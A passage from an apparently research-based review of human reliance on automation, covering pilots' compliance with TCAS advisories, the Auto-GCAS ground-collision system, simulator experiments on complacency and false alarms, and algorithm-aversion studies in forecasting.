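Airlines could measure compliance more precisely with their own flight recorders, but they usually keep those data private for commercial and legal reasons. IATA planned to add Method B to a dashboard for participating airlines in 2025. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation has received more reports of resolution advisories since 2022 than in earlier years, but the increase doesn't show whether pilots followed them any better.

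### How close the aircraft came

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical distance between the two aircraft when they were closest. They included only encounters with a single advisory in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. For seven crews who followed a "climb" or "descend" advisory, the distance averaged about 460 feet. It averaged about 280 feet for the 26 crews who did not respond, one of whom passed within 24 feet of the other aircraft's altitude. Two crews flew in the opposite direction to the advisory, and their distances were 129 and 69 feet.

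Crews who did not respond were involved in 26 of these 38 close encounters, although pilots failed to respond to fewer than a quarter of all "climb" and "descend" advisories. Ignoring the advisory may have left the aircraft close together, or pilots may have ignored TCAS when the other aircraft was near enough to see and they were confident they would not hit it.

Separating these explanations would require knowing how close the same aircraft would have come if the crew had obeyed. Radar data cannot show this, but a simulation of each encounter could. The difference is in the expected direction, and simulations in other safety studies also indicate that incorrect responses can leave a collision risk unresolved. But because only seven crews complied, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

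Level-off advisories showed no such pattern. Crews who responded weakly often passed with more room than those who followed the advisory properly. In most of these encounters, the controller had already assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart and the crews were going to level off anyway, so a late response broke the rule but probably did no harm. One pilot took more than 20 seconds to respond and still passed 952 feet from the other aircraft.

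### Why pilots did not follow

The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to follow resolution advisories, but EUROCONTROL and IATA had asked about this in an online survey of 3,800 pilots at the end of 2016. Of the 1,387 who had received an advisory in the previous five years, about 15% reported not following one. According to EUROCONTROL, pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories. (*TCAS RA not followed*, EUROCONTROL's one-page summary of the survey, mistakenly gives 15% as the share of advisories rather than of pilots.) The survey received 131 answers about why pilots had not followed an advisory.

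| Reason for not following the advisory | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft, or avoided it by sight | 45% |
| The advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 5% |
| A controller's instruction contradicted it | 4% |
| Other reasons | 16% |

Only six pilots said they did not follow an advisory because they distrusted TCAS. If pilots do not follow 11% of advisories, and distrust explains 5% of those cases, they reject about one advisory in 200 out of distrust.

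EUROCONTROL thought that about 38% of the answers might describe legitimate decisions, such as refusing to descend near the ground. That figure includes the six pilots who distrusted TCAS, apparently because EUROCONTROL assumed they had judged a particular advisory to be false. The survey does not show whether they had correctly identified a false advisory, which would make their distrust well calibrated, or distrusted TCAS in general, which would be undertrust.

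Pilots who relied on sight are harder to classify. They may have trusted TCAS but trusted their own eyes more, much as drivers in a familiar city trusted their own knowledge more than a navigation aid. But a pilot with a few seconds to spare can seldom be sure that the aircraft in view is the one TCAS has detected, or where it will go next. In one of EUROCONTROL's examples, a crew on approach ignored an advisory because they could see a light aircraft, which then turned and descended towards them. Another crew ignored a "descend" advisory because the other aircraft was climbing from below and going down seemed more dangerous.

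The rule for a single decision suggests that what a pilot sees is rarely a good enough reason to ignore an advisory. An unnecessary climb of 300 feet uses a little fuel and disturbs the passengers. If a collision is a million times worse, a pilot should follow the advisory whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds about one in a million. A glance out of the window cannot normally show that the chance is lower than that. So most of these decisions probably count as disuse, even though the pilots' main mistake was to trust themselves too much.

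Some of the other evidence is consistent with pilots relying on sight instead of the advisories. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they did follow. Aircraft fly more slowly at low altitude, which makes it easier for pilots to see one another in time. But in the radar data, pilots also complied poorly above 29,000 feet, where this is harder. By Method A, they had followed only 13 of 44 "climb" and "descend" advisories there, even after 12 seconds.

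Some pilots probably do not realise that they have responded badly. About a third of those who told EUROCONTROL that they had not followed an advisory said they had manoeuvred less than it required. That would be about 4% of all advisories, but by Method B pilots responded too weakly to 31%. A pilot who climbs too gently may well remember obeying TCAS. These weak responses look more like a lack of practice than a lack of trust. Practising with unannounced advisories also seems to help. Among pilots who had followed an advisory, 54% said their simulator sessions included unannounced ones, compared with 42% of those who had not followed one.

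The survey has other weaknesses. Pilots chose whether to take part and had to recall events from up to five years earlier. "Climb" advisories made up a much larger share of those they recalled than of those the European radar recorded, perhaps because an order to climb is more memorable than one to level off. Pilots may also have been more comfortable saying that they had the other aircraft in sight than that they distrusted a safety system.

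Pilots also have reason to think that many advisories are unnecessary. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) analysed 36,689 advisories around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and southern California. In the United States, an airliner may pass a light aircraft with 500 feet of vertical separation in clear weather. But TCAS can issue an advisory at any vertical separation under 600 feet, so these legal passes often trigger one. Such encounters produced 66% of the advisories. Another 7% came from aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, because TCAS has no data on the crew's intention to level off and assumes that the climb or descent will continue.

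About three quarters of the advisories may therefore have come from normal, safe flying. The International Civil Aviation Organization calls an advisory unnecessary if TCAS worked as specified but there was no risk of collision. As with other alarms for rare hazards, it is not sensible to ignore advisories just because a high share are unnecessary. In roughly four out of five of these advisories, the crew only had to keep their current vertical speed within limits or reduce it.

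Pilots who get used to harmless advisories may treat the next one as information instead of an order. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often delay responding to "level off" until they reach their assigned height. FlightGlobal reports that the controllers' association wants its members not to ask pilots to hold a high rate of climb or descent until they reach their assigned height unless necessary. Fewer aircraft would then approach each other fast enough to set off TCAS.

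These sources suggest that pilots openly reject about a tenth of advisories, if no response and an opposite response count as rejection. The most common reason they give is that they trusted what they could see, and outright distrust is a minor reason. Weak responses are more common, but many are probably slow or unpractised attempts to comply, which better training could address. The only cockpit measure EUROCONTROL found that would limit the harm once a pilot fails to respond properly is an autopilot that can fly the advisory.

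### Auto-GCAS takes over from the pilot

The US Air Force has taken this approach to a different hazard. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up or passed out in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pilots can switch off, takes control just before such a crash, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot.

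*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011) traces the system's development from 1984. The system locates the aircraft on a digital map and compares its projected path with the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

Earlier systems had only warned the pilot. They gave so many unwanted warnings that some pilots turned them off, and they could not help a pilot who was unconscious. A Pentagon safety group examined fighter and attack aircraft in 2005 and 2006 and found that the rate of these crashes had not fallen despite the many added warning systems.

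The designers of Auto-GCAS worked to three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

It may seem odd to put the system's whole purpose last. But a system that interrupts pilots during combat or training will save nobody if they switch it off. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes that had occurred in the past. Suppose that a more cautious version could prevent all of them but would interrupt pilots more often. If more than 2% of pilots switched off the cautious version because of this, and none switched off the other, the cautious version would save fewer lives. (This assumes that the pilots who switch it off are as likely to crash as the rest.)

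### The nuisance budget

To apply the second rule, the designers had to know when pilots would think an automatic recovery came too early. Test pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

Engineers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests showed that time was the better measure. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. This interval is the nuisance budget. The same figure could be used for different aircraft because the calculation of the last moment already includes how hard each aircraft can pull up. The recovery also had to be as forceful as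 one the pilot would make, since a gentler one would have to begin earlier.

The system must begin its recovery a little sooner in case the map, the sensors or the aircraft's predicted path is slightly wrong. The engineers had to fit all these margins into 1.5 seconds.

The tests also showed why a warning could never have satisfied the pilots. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a warning that leaves enough time has to come before the 1.5-second budget begins, and pilots will regard it as a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a nuisance-free warning for this hazard, and that the recovery had to be automatic. TCAS has a similar constraint, because it must allow a crew five seconds to react, and in that time two aircraft that seem likely to collide may turn out to be levelling off.

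### What the test pilots and engineers thought

Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base online and then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. They also valued its record in tests and its use of the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training for recovery.

The pilots particularly liked the two chevrons, or arrow-shaped marks, that appear on the transparent screen in front of them and move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point at which Auto-GCAS will act. Pilots could see a recovery coming, so they were less likely to be surprised by it.

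These interviews explain why experienced users accepted the system, but they are weak evidence about pilots in general because the test pilots knew Auto-GCAS unusually well and had seen it work many times. The interviews also recorded what the pilots thought, not how often anyone switched the system off.

Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers and asked them to mark on Lee and See's graph of trust against capability where they had started and where they were now. Testing had moved the engineers closer to the diagonal, but on average they still trusted the system slightly less than they thought it deserved. The engineers called this healthy scepticism and saw it as part of their duty to the pilots. Slight undertrust leads an engineer to do some extra testing, but a pilot who acts on it by switching the system off loses its protection.

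Out of ten levels of automation, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots chose the one in which the computer does the whole job and then tells the pilot what it has done. This suggests that people, even fighter pilots, who are said to hate giving up control, may accept a great deal of automation if it acts only when they would want it to.

### Auto-GCAS in service

The Air Force began using Auto-GCAS in its F-16s in September 2014. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, reports that by February 2015 the system had been credited with saving its first F-16, over Syria.

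A save of this kind is unusually good evidence about the harm disuse can cause, because investigators can seldom identify an accident that automation prevented. Auto-GCAS takes over only when the pilot has at most a second or two left to avoid a crash. If the pilot is unconscious or disoriented at that point, investigators can be fairly sure the aircraft would have crashed without it. They can be less sure if the pilot is alert and flying low on purpose, since the pilot might have pulled up in time.

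Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017). Most pilots received Auto-GCAS well, and the researchers judged their trust generally appropriate. The lives the system had saved helped build that trust. Pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware, which may have protected their opinion of the system as a whole. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. Fear of embarrassment would have given even pilots who fully trusted the system a reason to switch it off.

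The study also supported a worry about overtrust. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots who believed Auto-GCAS would always save them might fly more aggressively, or even use it as a combat tool. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. The chevrons could undermine that assumption, because pilots can use them to judge how much lower they can go. Ho and colleagues found that this cue could change how pilots fly on operations.

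Such a change would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. If the system prevents 98% of crashes into the ground, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations for as many to die as without it. However, the 98% comes from past accidents, in which pilots were not relying on an automatic recovery. Pilots who deliberately fly closer to the ground may meet situations that the designers did not plan for, such as an error in the terrain map that would not have mattered a few hundred feet higher. The system might then save a smaller share of pilots, so a smaller increase in risky flying would cancel its benefit. If it saved only 80%, for example, five times as many dangerous situations would be enough.

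## Simulator experiments: how reliability, false alarms and misses change reliance

Pilots all use much the same TCAS, so radar recordings cannot show how they would respond to a version that gave fewer needless advisories or missed more aircraft. In a simulator, an experimenter can change how often an aid errs and measure how people's behavior changes.

Participants in these experiments usually do several tasks at once on a computer. They might use a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an automated aid helps them watch gauges for faults. Without the other tasks, they would have little reason to stop watching the gauges. The experimenter programs the faults and the aid's errors in advance. One group may get an aid that catches nine faults in ten and another group an aid that catches six, with everything else the same. If the experimenter assigns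 people to the groups at random, the aid's reliability is the only systematic difference between them.

### The 1993 complacency experiment

Accident investigators had been writing about complacency for two decades before *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured its effect on performance. Each of the 40 participants completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

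The program produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For some participants the routine always caught 14 of them, and for others nine. For the rest, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant reliability spotted about a third of its failures, while people whose routine kept changing spotted about four fifths.

People became complacent even with a routine that missed seven malfunctions in 16, so consistent performance seems to have mattered more than good performance. People who see a system behave the same way for long enough probably settle on how much to watch it and give the rest of their attention to the work they must do by hand. They have no chance to do so when the system's reliability rises and falls every ten minutes.

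Participants whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and participants with other tasks missed them because they were attending to something else. The Royal Majesty case is similar, in that the officers had other duties and a GPS that had long worked well.

### How much checking is enough

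Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly among three tasks will sometimes be looking away from the gauges when a failure occurs. Complacency means checking less often than one should, so the experimenter must first work out how often one should check.

The value of constant checking can differ a great deal between two groups in the same experiment. Suppose each failure stays visible for ten seconds, so catching every one takes a glance every ten seconds. The routine that misses seven malfunctions in ten minutes would require about nine glances per failure, and the one that misses two would require 30. If overlooking a failure does as much harm as the attention lost to 20 glances, constant checking is worthwhile with the poor routine but not with the good one. A participant who overlooks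 the good routine's failures may therefore be dividing their attention sensibly.

Parasuraman and Manzey answered this objection in a 2010 review. They accepted that researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough, and cited experiments that had one. In these experiments, an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and the experimenters knew which readings a person would have to look up to confirm each diagnosis. Participants often looked up fewer than that, so they checked too little by a standard that applied whether or not the aid was wrong.

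The 1993 results also contain a partial answer. The changing routine missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions every ten minutes, between the two constant rates. If people had simply matched their checking to the number of failures, the group with the changing routine would have scored between the other two groups, but it did better than both. This is not conclusive, because it makes sense to check more often when a system's reliability may have changed since the last look.

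The review concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with practice alone.

### Errors of omission and commission

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias, a closely related idea, as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because a faulty sensor reported a fire.

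Both are forms of over-reliance, and an experiment that counts only these errors will make people look too trusting. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) also counted rejections of sound advice. In a simulation that scored participants by how far they missed a target, an aid gave sound advice on eight trials and faulty advice on four. Participants followed 75% of the sound advice and 68% of the faulty advice, so they could barely tell one from the other. The average participant rejected sound advice about twice and followed faulty advice nearly three times. Among participants who followed some sound advice and rejected some, rejecting it roughly doubled the average miss, from 33 to 69.

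The experimenters chose how often the aid was wrong, and that rate affects the balance between the two errors, as it did in the experiment with the contrast detector. If the aid had been wrong on one trial in ten, the same behaviour would have produced about 23 rejections of good advice and seven acceptances of bad advice in 100 trials.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

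### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer divided people's dependence on an alarm into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on as normal while it is silent. Reliance usually has a broader meaning, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) value these terms in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* because they describe only behaviour, which a researcher can record without guessing at anyone's trust.

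A person can comply with an alarm without relying on its silence. For example, a householder may leave the building every time the smoke alarm sounds but still get up at night to sniff for smoke.

Meyer expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance on silence. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested the effect on student pilots of lowering an alarm's cut-off, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. The pilots used a joystick for a tracking task in the middle of the screen while a display in the corner showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to identify any that would pass within three miles. An automatic alert helped them, and both versions of it were correct for 60 of 80 aircraft.

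| | Equal numbers of each error | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflicts the alert caught** | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| **False alarms** | 10 of 34 safe aircraft | 16 of 34 safe aircraft |
| **Share of alarms that were true** | 78% | 72% |
| **Share of silences that were right** | 71% | 82% |

Pilots with the second version complied less, as Meyer would predict, but they were better at both the tracking task and telling conflicts from safe aircraft. When an alert seldom misses, a pilot can ignore the traffic display until the alert sounds. Slower responses may also have helped, since conflicts are easier to judge as aircraft get closer. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses.

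That advice suits conditions like those in the experiment, where more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so even the version with many false alarms was right nearly three times out of four when it sounded. Where conflicts are rare, almost all alarms from the same alert would be false, and pilots might well start to ignore it.

### Crying wolf

After many false alarms, people respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but more slowly when only 25% were.

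Their own experiments, with 256 participants in all, covered a wider range. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered supplies by doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer that sounded when they decided wrongly, and then saw the system's exact error rates. They could not inspect the containers themselves.

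Students responded to almost all alarms in the groups where 70% or 90% were true. In the group where only 10% were true, students responded to about 16% by the second half of the experiment. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all.

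Students were mostly right to ignore these alarms. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so on any single decision they could expect to score more by ignoring an alarm that was less than 50% likely to be true. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and these three groups completed more orders than the others. The students who lost points had kept answering alarms that were mostly false. The experiment therefore shows that people adjust to the share of alarms that are true, but it does not show that they would ignore the same alarms if missing a hazard were 1,000 times as bad as responding needlessly.

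Students were slower to stop relying on the system's approvals than on its alarms. They left over 90% of the approved containers alone in every group except the one where approvals were right only 41% of the time. Even in that group, only two students did what worked best, which was to treat nearly every approval as an alarm. By the usual standard, the rest were misusing the system by relying too much on its approvals.

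In the second experiment, students could check whether an alarm was true before responding, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. Making the check more laborious did not change this, but the workload from other tasks did. Letting people verify alarms easily may therefore be a better remedy than a stricter cut-off, if they have time to check.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms affect only compliance. Manzey and colleagues cite several studies that support Meyer's division and others in which false alarms also made people rely less on the system's silence. One plausible reason is that people notice false alarms but may never learn of a miss, so false alarms do more damage to trust in the whole system.

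Research on drivers is even less consistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds once there were false alarms, whether the system was more or less reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied with warnings about equally often whatever the rate of false alarms. In one, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

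### When an aid is worse than none

People often underuse good aids and overuse poor ones. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid whose sensitivity, *d*′, was 3, which means it can be right about 93% of the time if the two answers are equally common. The aid also showed its level of certainty, yet participants did almost as badly as the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would predict. Pairs of people combined their judgements much better than a person and the aid did.

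Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007, from a synthesis of earlier experiments, that an aid with a reliability below about 70% leaves people worse off than no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still puts the critical level at 70% to 75%. People could ignore a poor aid and, apart from the distraction, do as well as they would without it, so the loss is mainly evidence of misuse. They seem to keep depending on such aids because it saves effort for their other tasks.

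The 70% figure is a useful warning about weak aids, but it is not a fixed threshold, because whether an aid helps depends on how well people perform without it.

An aid's overall reliability also does not show whether its errors are misses or false alarms. If a hazard is present on one occasion in 1,000, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time but useless. The theoretical alarm that was true one time in 11 would still have been well worth obeying. The 70% estimate therefore applies best to tasks like those in the laboratory, where hazards are common and the two kinds of error do similar harm.

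### Army aviators with a choice of automation

In the US Army experiment by Ranes and colleagues, published as a 2026 technical report, the 17 aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Equal use may have been reasonable, because someone doing four tasks at once might do worse on the handed-over tasks than even the 70% reliable version. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough.

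Each additional 10% of the time with the automation on was associated with a gain of about one point in the task score. That estimate combines both levels of reliability, so it does not show whether the 70% reliable version helped. The aviators did not find the work any easier when they used the automation more, perhaps because they kept checking it.

Without a prompt, the aviators switched on automation for managing resources in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking a target in 51, but for radio communications in only 25 and for monitoring the aircraft's systems in 24. Participants in the 1993 experiment could not choose what to automate, and their automated routine took over monitoring. The aviators also kept automation on for longer when they had switched it on unprompted.

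The aviators' trust did not predict their use of the automation, but the sample was so small that it could easily have missed a correlation as strong as the 0.45 between trust and compliance in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Each of the aviators' trials also lasted only about five minutes, whereas complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in the 1993 study.

### Choosing a diversion airport

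In an earlier study, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues asked 32 professional airline pilots to choose another airport when something went wrong on a simulated flight. The AI system in the study was in fact a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. Eight pilots received up to three recommendations, eight saw highlights throughout the flight that marked possible problems at nearby airports, eight had both, and eight had only a table of information about each airport.

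In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for the many other flights that would also divert there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system took account only of what the table showed. Even so, six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the table. The other two pilots with recommendations did consider the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations. Offering options instead of a single answer, as the pilots' federations want AI to do, did not prevent over-reliance here.

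Four pilots with highlights alone made the same mistake, as did three with both forms of help. The system had marked in red slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. Several pilots found the red hard to ignore, although they knew the runways were safe.

The groups were very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that recommendations made over-reliance six times as likely, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 39 times. The difference between six pilots and one was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). If one of those six had thought of the traffic, *p* would have risen to about 0.06, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

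The same system saved time in another scenario, an engine failure. Pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with only the table, and pilots with both forms of help about two minutes sooner. Nearly everyone chose the same airport, so the faster decisions do not seem to have been worse.

The experiment was much better suited to finding over-reliance than under-reliance, because the system never had important information that pilots would otherwise have missed. The researchers had expected pilots to resist its advice to take a passenger with a suspected heart attack to Casablanca, but 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who saw no advice. The experiment therefore could not show how often pilots would reject good advice that they did not already agree with.

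### What a simulator leaves out

Mistakes in a simulator don't hurt anyone, and the students in the simulated chemical plant stood to lose only a few euros. This may have made them readier to ignore an alarm than a real operator would be. But people who know that researchers are watching, and that something is likely to go wrong, may also be more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift. The lack of real stakes could make either misuse or disuse look more common than it is.

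Failures are also far more frequent in these experiments than in highly reliable real systems. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in ten million hours. The better routine in the 1993 experiment failed 12 times an hour, or 120 million times as often. If a system fails once in ten million hours, a pilot who flies with it for 20,000 hours has about a 1 in 500 chance of ever seeing it fail. People probably check such a system less than they check any laboratory aid, but each check is much less likely to find a problem, so the experiments cannot show whether they check too little.

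Making a simulator experiment more realistic can reduce its sample size. Zhang and colleagues used real pilots and a detailed cockpit, but tested each pilot alone because recruiting pairs would have made their already small sample even smaller. On a real flight, a second pilot might have asked about the traffic at Hanover.

Experience with the automation is even harder to reproduce. The Army's aviators had flown for an average of about 2,200 hours, but they had only just learned to use the experiment's automation. A two-hour experiment cannot recreate what happens when an airline pilot uses the same autopilot for a decade, learns from colleagues how it behaves, and gradually loses the skill of flying without it, as the Asiana trainee probably did.

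## Forecasting experiments: rejecting an algorithm after seeing it err

Short experiments are better for studying forecasting than flying, because people often decide whether to use a forecasting program after seeing only a few of its results. Many people reject such a program once they have seen it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. An algorithm here is any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast, from a weighted sum of exam marks to a neural network.

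Rejecting an algorithm is disuse only if the algorithm is better than the alternative, which it often is. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a review of 136 studies on predicting people's health and behaviour, which found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also describe "softer" forms of aversion, such as preferring a human forecaster without clear evidence about whether the human or the algorithm is better. That preference may be a mistake, but nobody can call it disuse without knowing how the two compare.

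### The 2015 experiments

In the first of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They read real data on past business students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank for success among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer and career progress after two years. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants learned that thoughtful analysts had built it using data on hundreds of past students.

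The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate each was. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for all of the next ten students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

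The second study showed both forecasters to all 206 participants and varied how they were paid. In two online studies, participants instead ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. All but one group made ten practice forecasts, and then everyone made one paid forecast, which earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each place it was off. In the last study, people chose between the model's forecasts of the business students and an earlier participant's.

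| Study | Model's average error | Human's average error | Average bonus lost by using the human | Fall in choice of model: all who saw both | Fall in choice of model: those who saw it win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Students, first study** (361 people) | 22.1 | 26.6 | $0.40 of up to $10 | 41 points | 33 points |
| **Students, payment varied** (206) | 22.6 | 28.6 | $0.68 of up to $10 | No comparison group | No comparison group |
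| **Airlines** (410) | 4.5 | 8.9 | $0.17 of up to $1 | 13 points | 10 points |
| **Airlines, repeated** (1,036) | 4.3 | 8.3 | $0.20 of up to $1 | 16 points | 12 points |
| **Students, another person's forecasts** (354) | 22.0 | 26.6 | $0.41 of up to $10 | 24 points | 17 points |

The last two columns compare people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model's forecasts. They give the largest falls in the share choosing the model, in percentage points, that are consistent with the paper's significance tests. The true falls are within a tenth of these figures if 30% to 70% of the people compared chose the model.

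In every study, people who had seen both forecasters were less likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better than the human. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. In all the groups, choosing the human cost people between 22% and 41% of the bonus they could have expected from the model.

The effect was weaker in the airline studies. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger one because some similar studies conducted before the smaller one had found weaker effects. In the smaller study, the fall in choosing the model was not statistically significant among people who had seen it outperform the human forecasts.

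### Why seeing the model win did not save it

Both the model and the participants forecast poorly in the student task. Placing every student in the middle of the class would have given an average error of about 25 percentiles. The model did only slightly better than that, and the participants did slightly worse. A participant who saw both sets of forecasts would have seen the model miss by a wide margin repeatedly. The model's advantage appeared only in the average, and 29 of the 90 people who saw both in the first study saw no advantage even on average. Those 29 people had some reason to prefer their own forecasts, though they also knew that the model drew on hundreds of students and they had seen only 15.

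The model's advantage was much clearer in the airline task, where its errors were about half the size of the participants'. More than nine in ten of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and its popularity fell less.

Participants also greatly overestimated the model at first. In the first study, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so only 18% of the time. The estimate was 28% among people who saw only the model's forecasts and 37% among people who saw both forecasters. Seeing the model's forecasts brought people's trust closer to its real ability, but their trust was still too high.

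People overestimated their own accuracy as much as the model's, but corrected this mistake less. Those who had seen neither forecaster perform expected to hit the target 37% of the time, and those who had seen both expected 32%, but the real figure was 14%. On Lee and See's graph, these people overtrusted the model, yet most of them still disused it because they also overtrusted themselves. Better-calibrated trust in a machine does not guarantee better decisions if people misjudge the alternative.

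Even this doesn't fully explain the choice, because people who had seen both still expected the model to hit the target slightly more often than they would. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, so the model apparently had to seem clearly better to be chosen.

Dietvorst later tested one reason people reject algorithms. They tend to ask whether an algorithm will meet an accuracy goal, when they should ask whether it will do better than they would. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Dietvorst works, participants in one experiment learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal, and they stuck with human forecasts even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Like people who abandon an algorithm after its first error, they held it to a standard that human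 forecasters also fail to meet.

People's confidence in their own forecasts also affected whether they chose the model. In the second study, fewer people chose it when they were paid for coming within 20 percentiles instead of five. The easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts but did not change their confidence in the model's. People were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though this comparison is between separate studies.

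### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues had proposed another cause, the perfect automation schema. If people expect machines to be almost perfect, a machine's error contradicts that expectation, so they notice and remember it. A human error surprises them less because they expect other people to make mistakes. They should therefore trust a machine more than a person at first, but lose trust in it faster when it makes mistakes.

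Some evidence supports this. According to the paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people who held the schema more strongly lost more trust in automation after it erred. Later researchers split the schema into high expectations and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted a loss of trust after errors. This belief is very close to the deterministic standard. People who do not hold it can have high expectations of a machine and still trust it after an error.

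The 2015 experiments fit the theory less well. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right. That was far short of perfection, though far more than the six it got. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting about two.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) tested the theory with a simulated medical X-ray task. Participants received advice described as coming from an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe a pattern that contradicts both predictions. People trust AI less than human experts from the start. Trust in both then changes in the same way, falling after a failure and recovering slowly as correct advice accumulates.

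The starting points may differ because the studies compared algorithms with different kinds of people. Participants in the 2015 studies compared a statistical model with an amateur, usually themselves, whereas Rieger and colleagues compared AI with an expert. Someone can consistently trust a formula more than themselves and a radiologist more than a formula.

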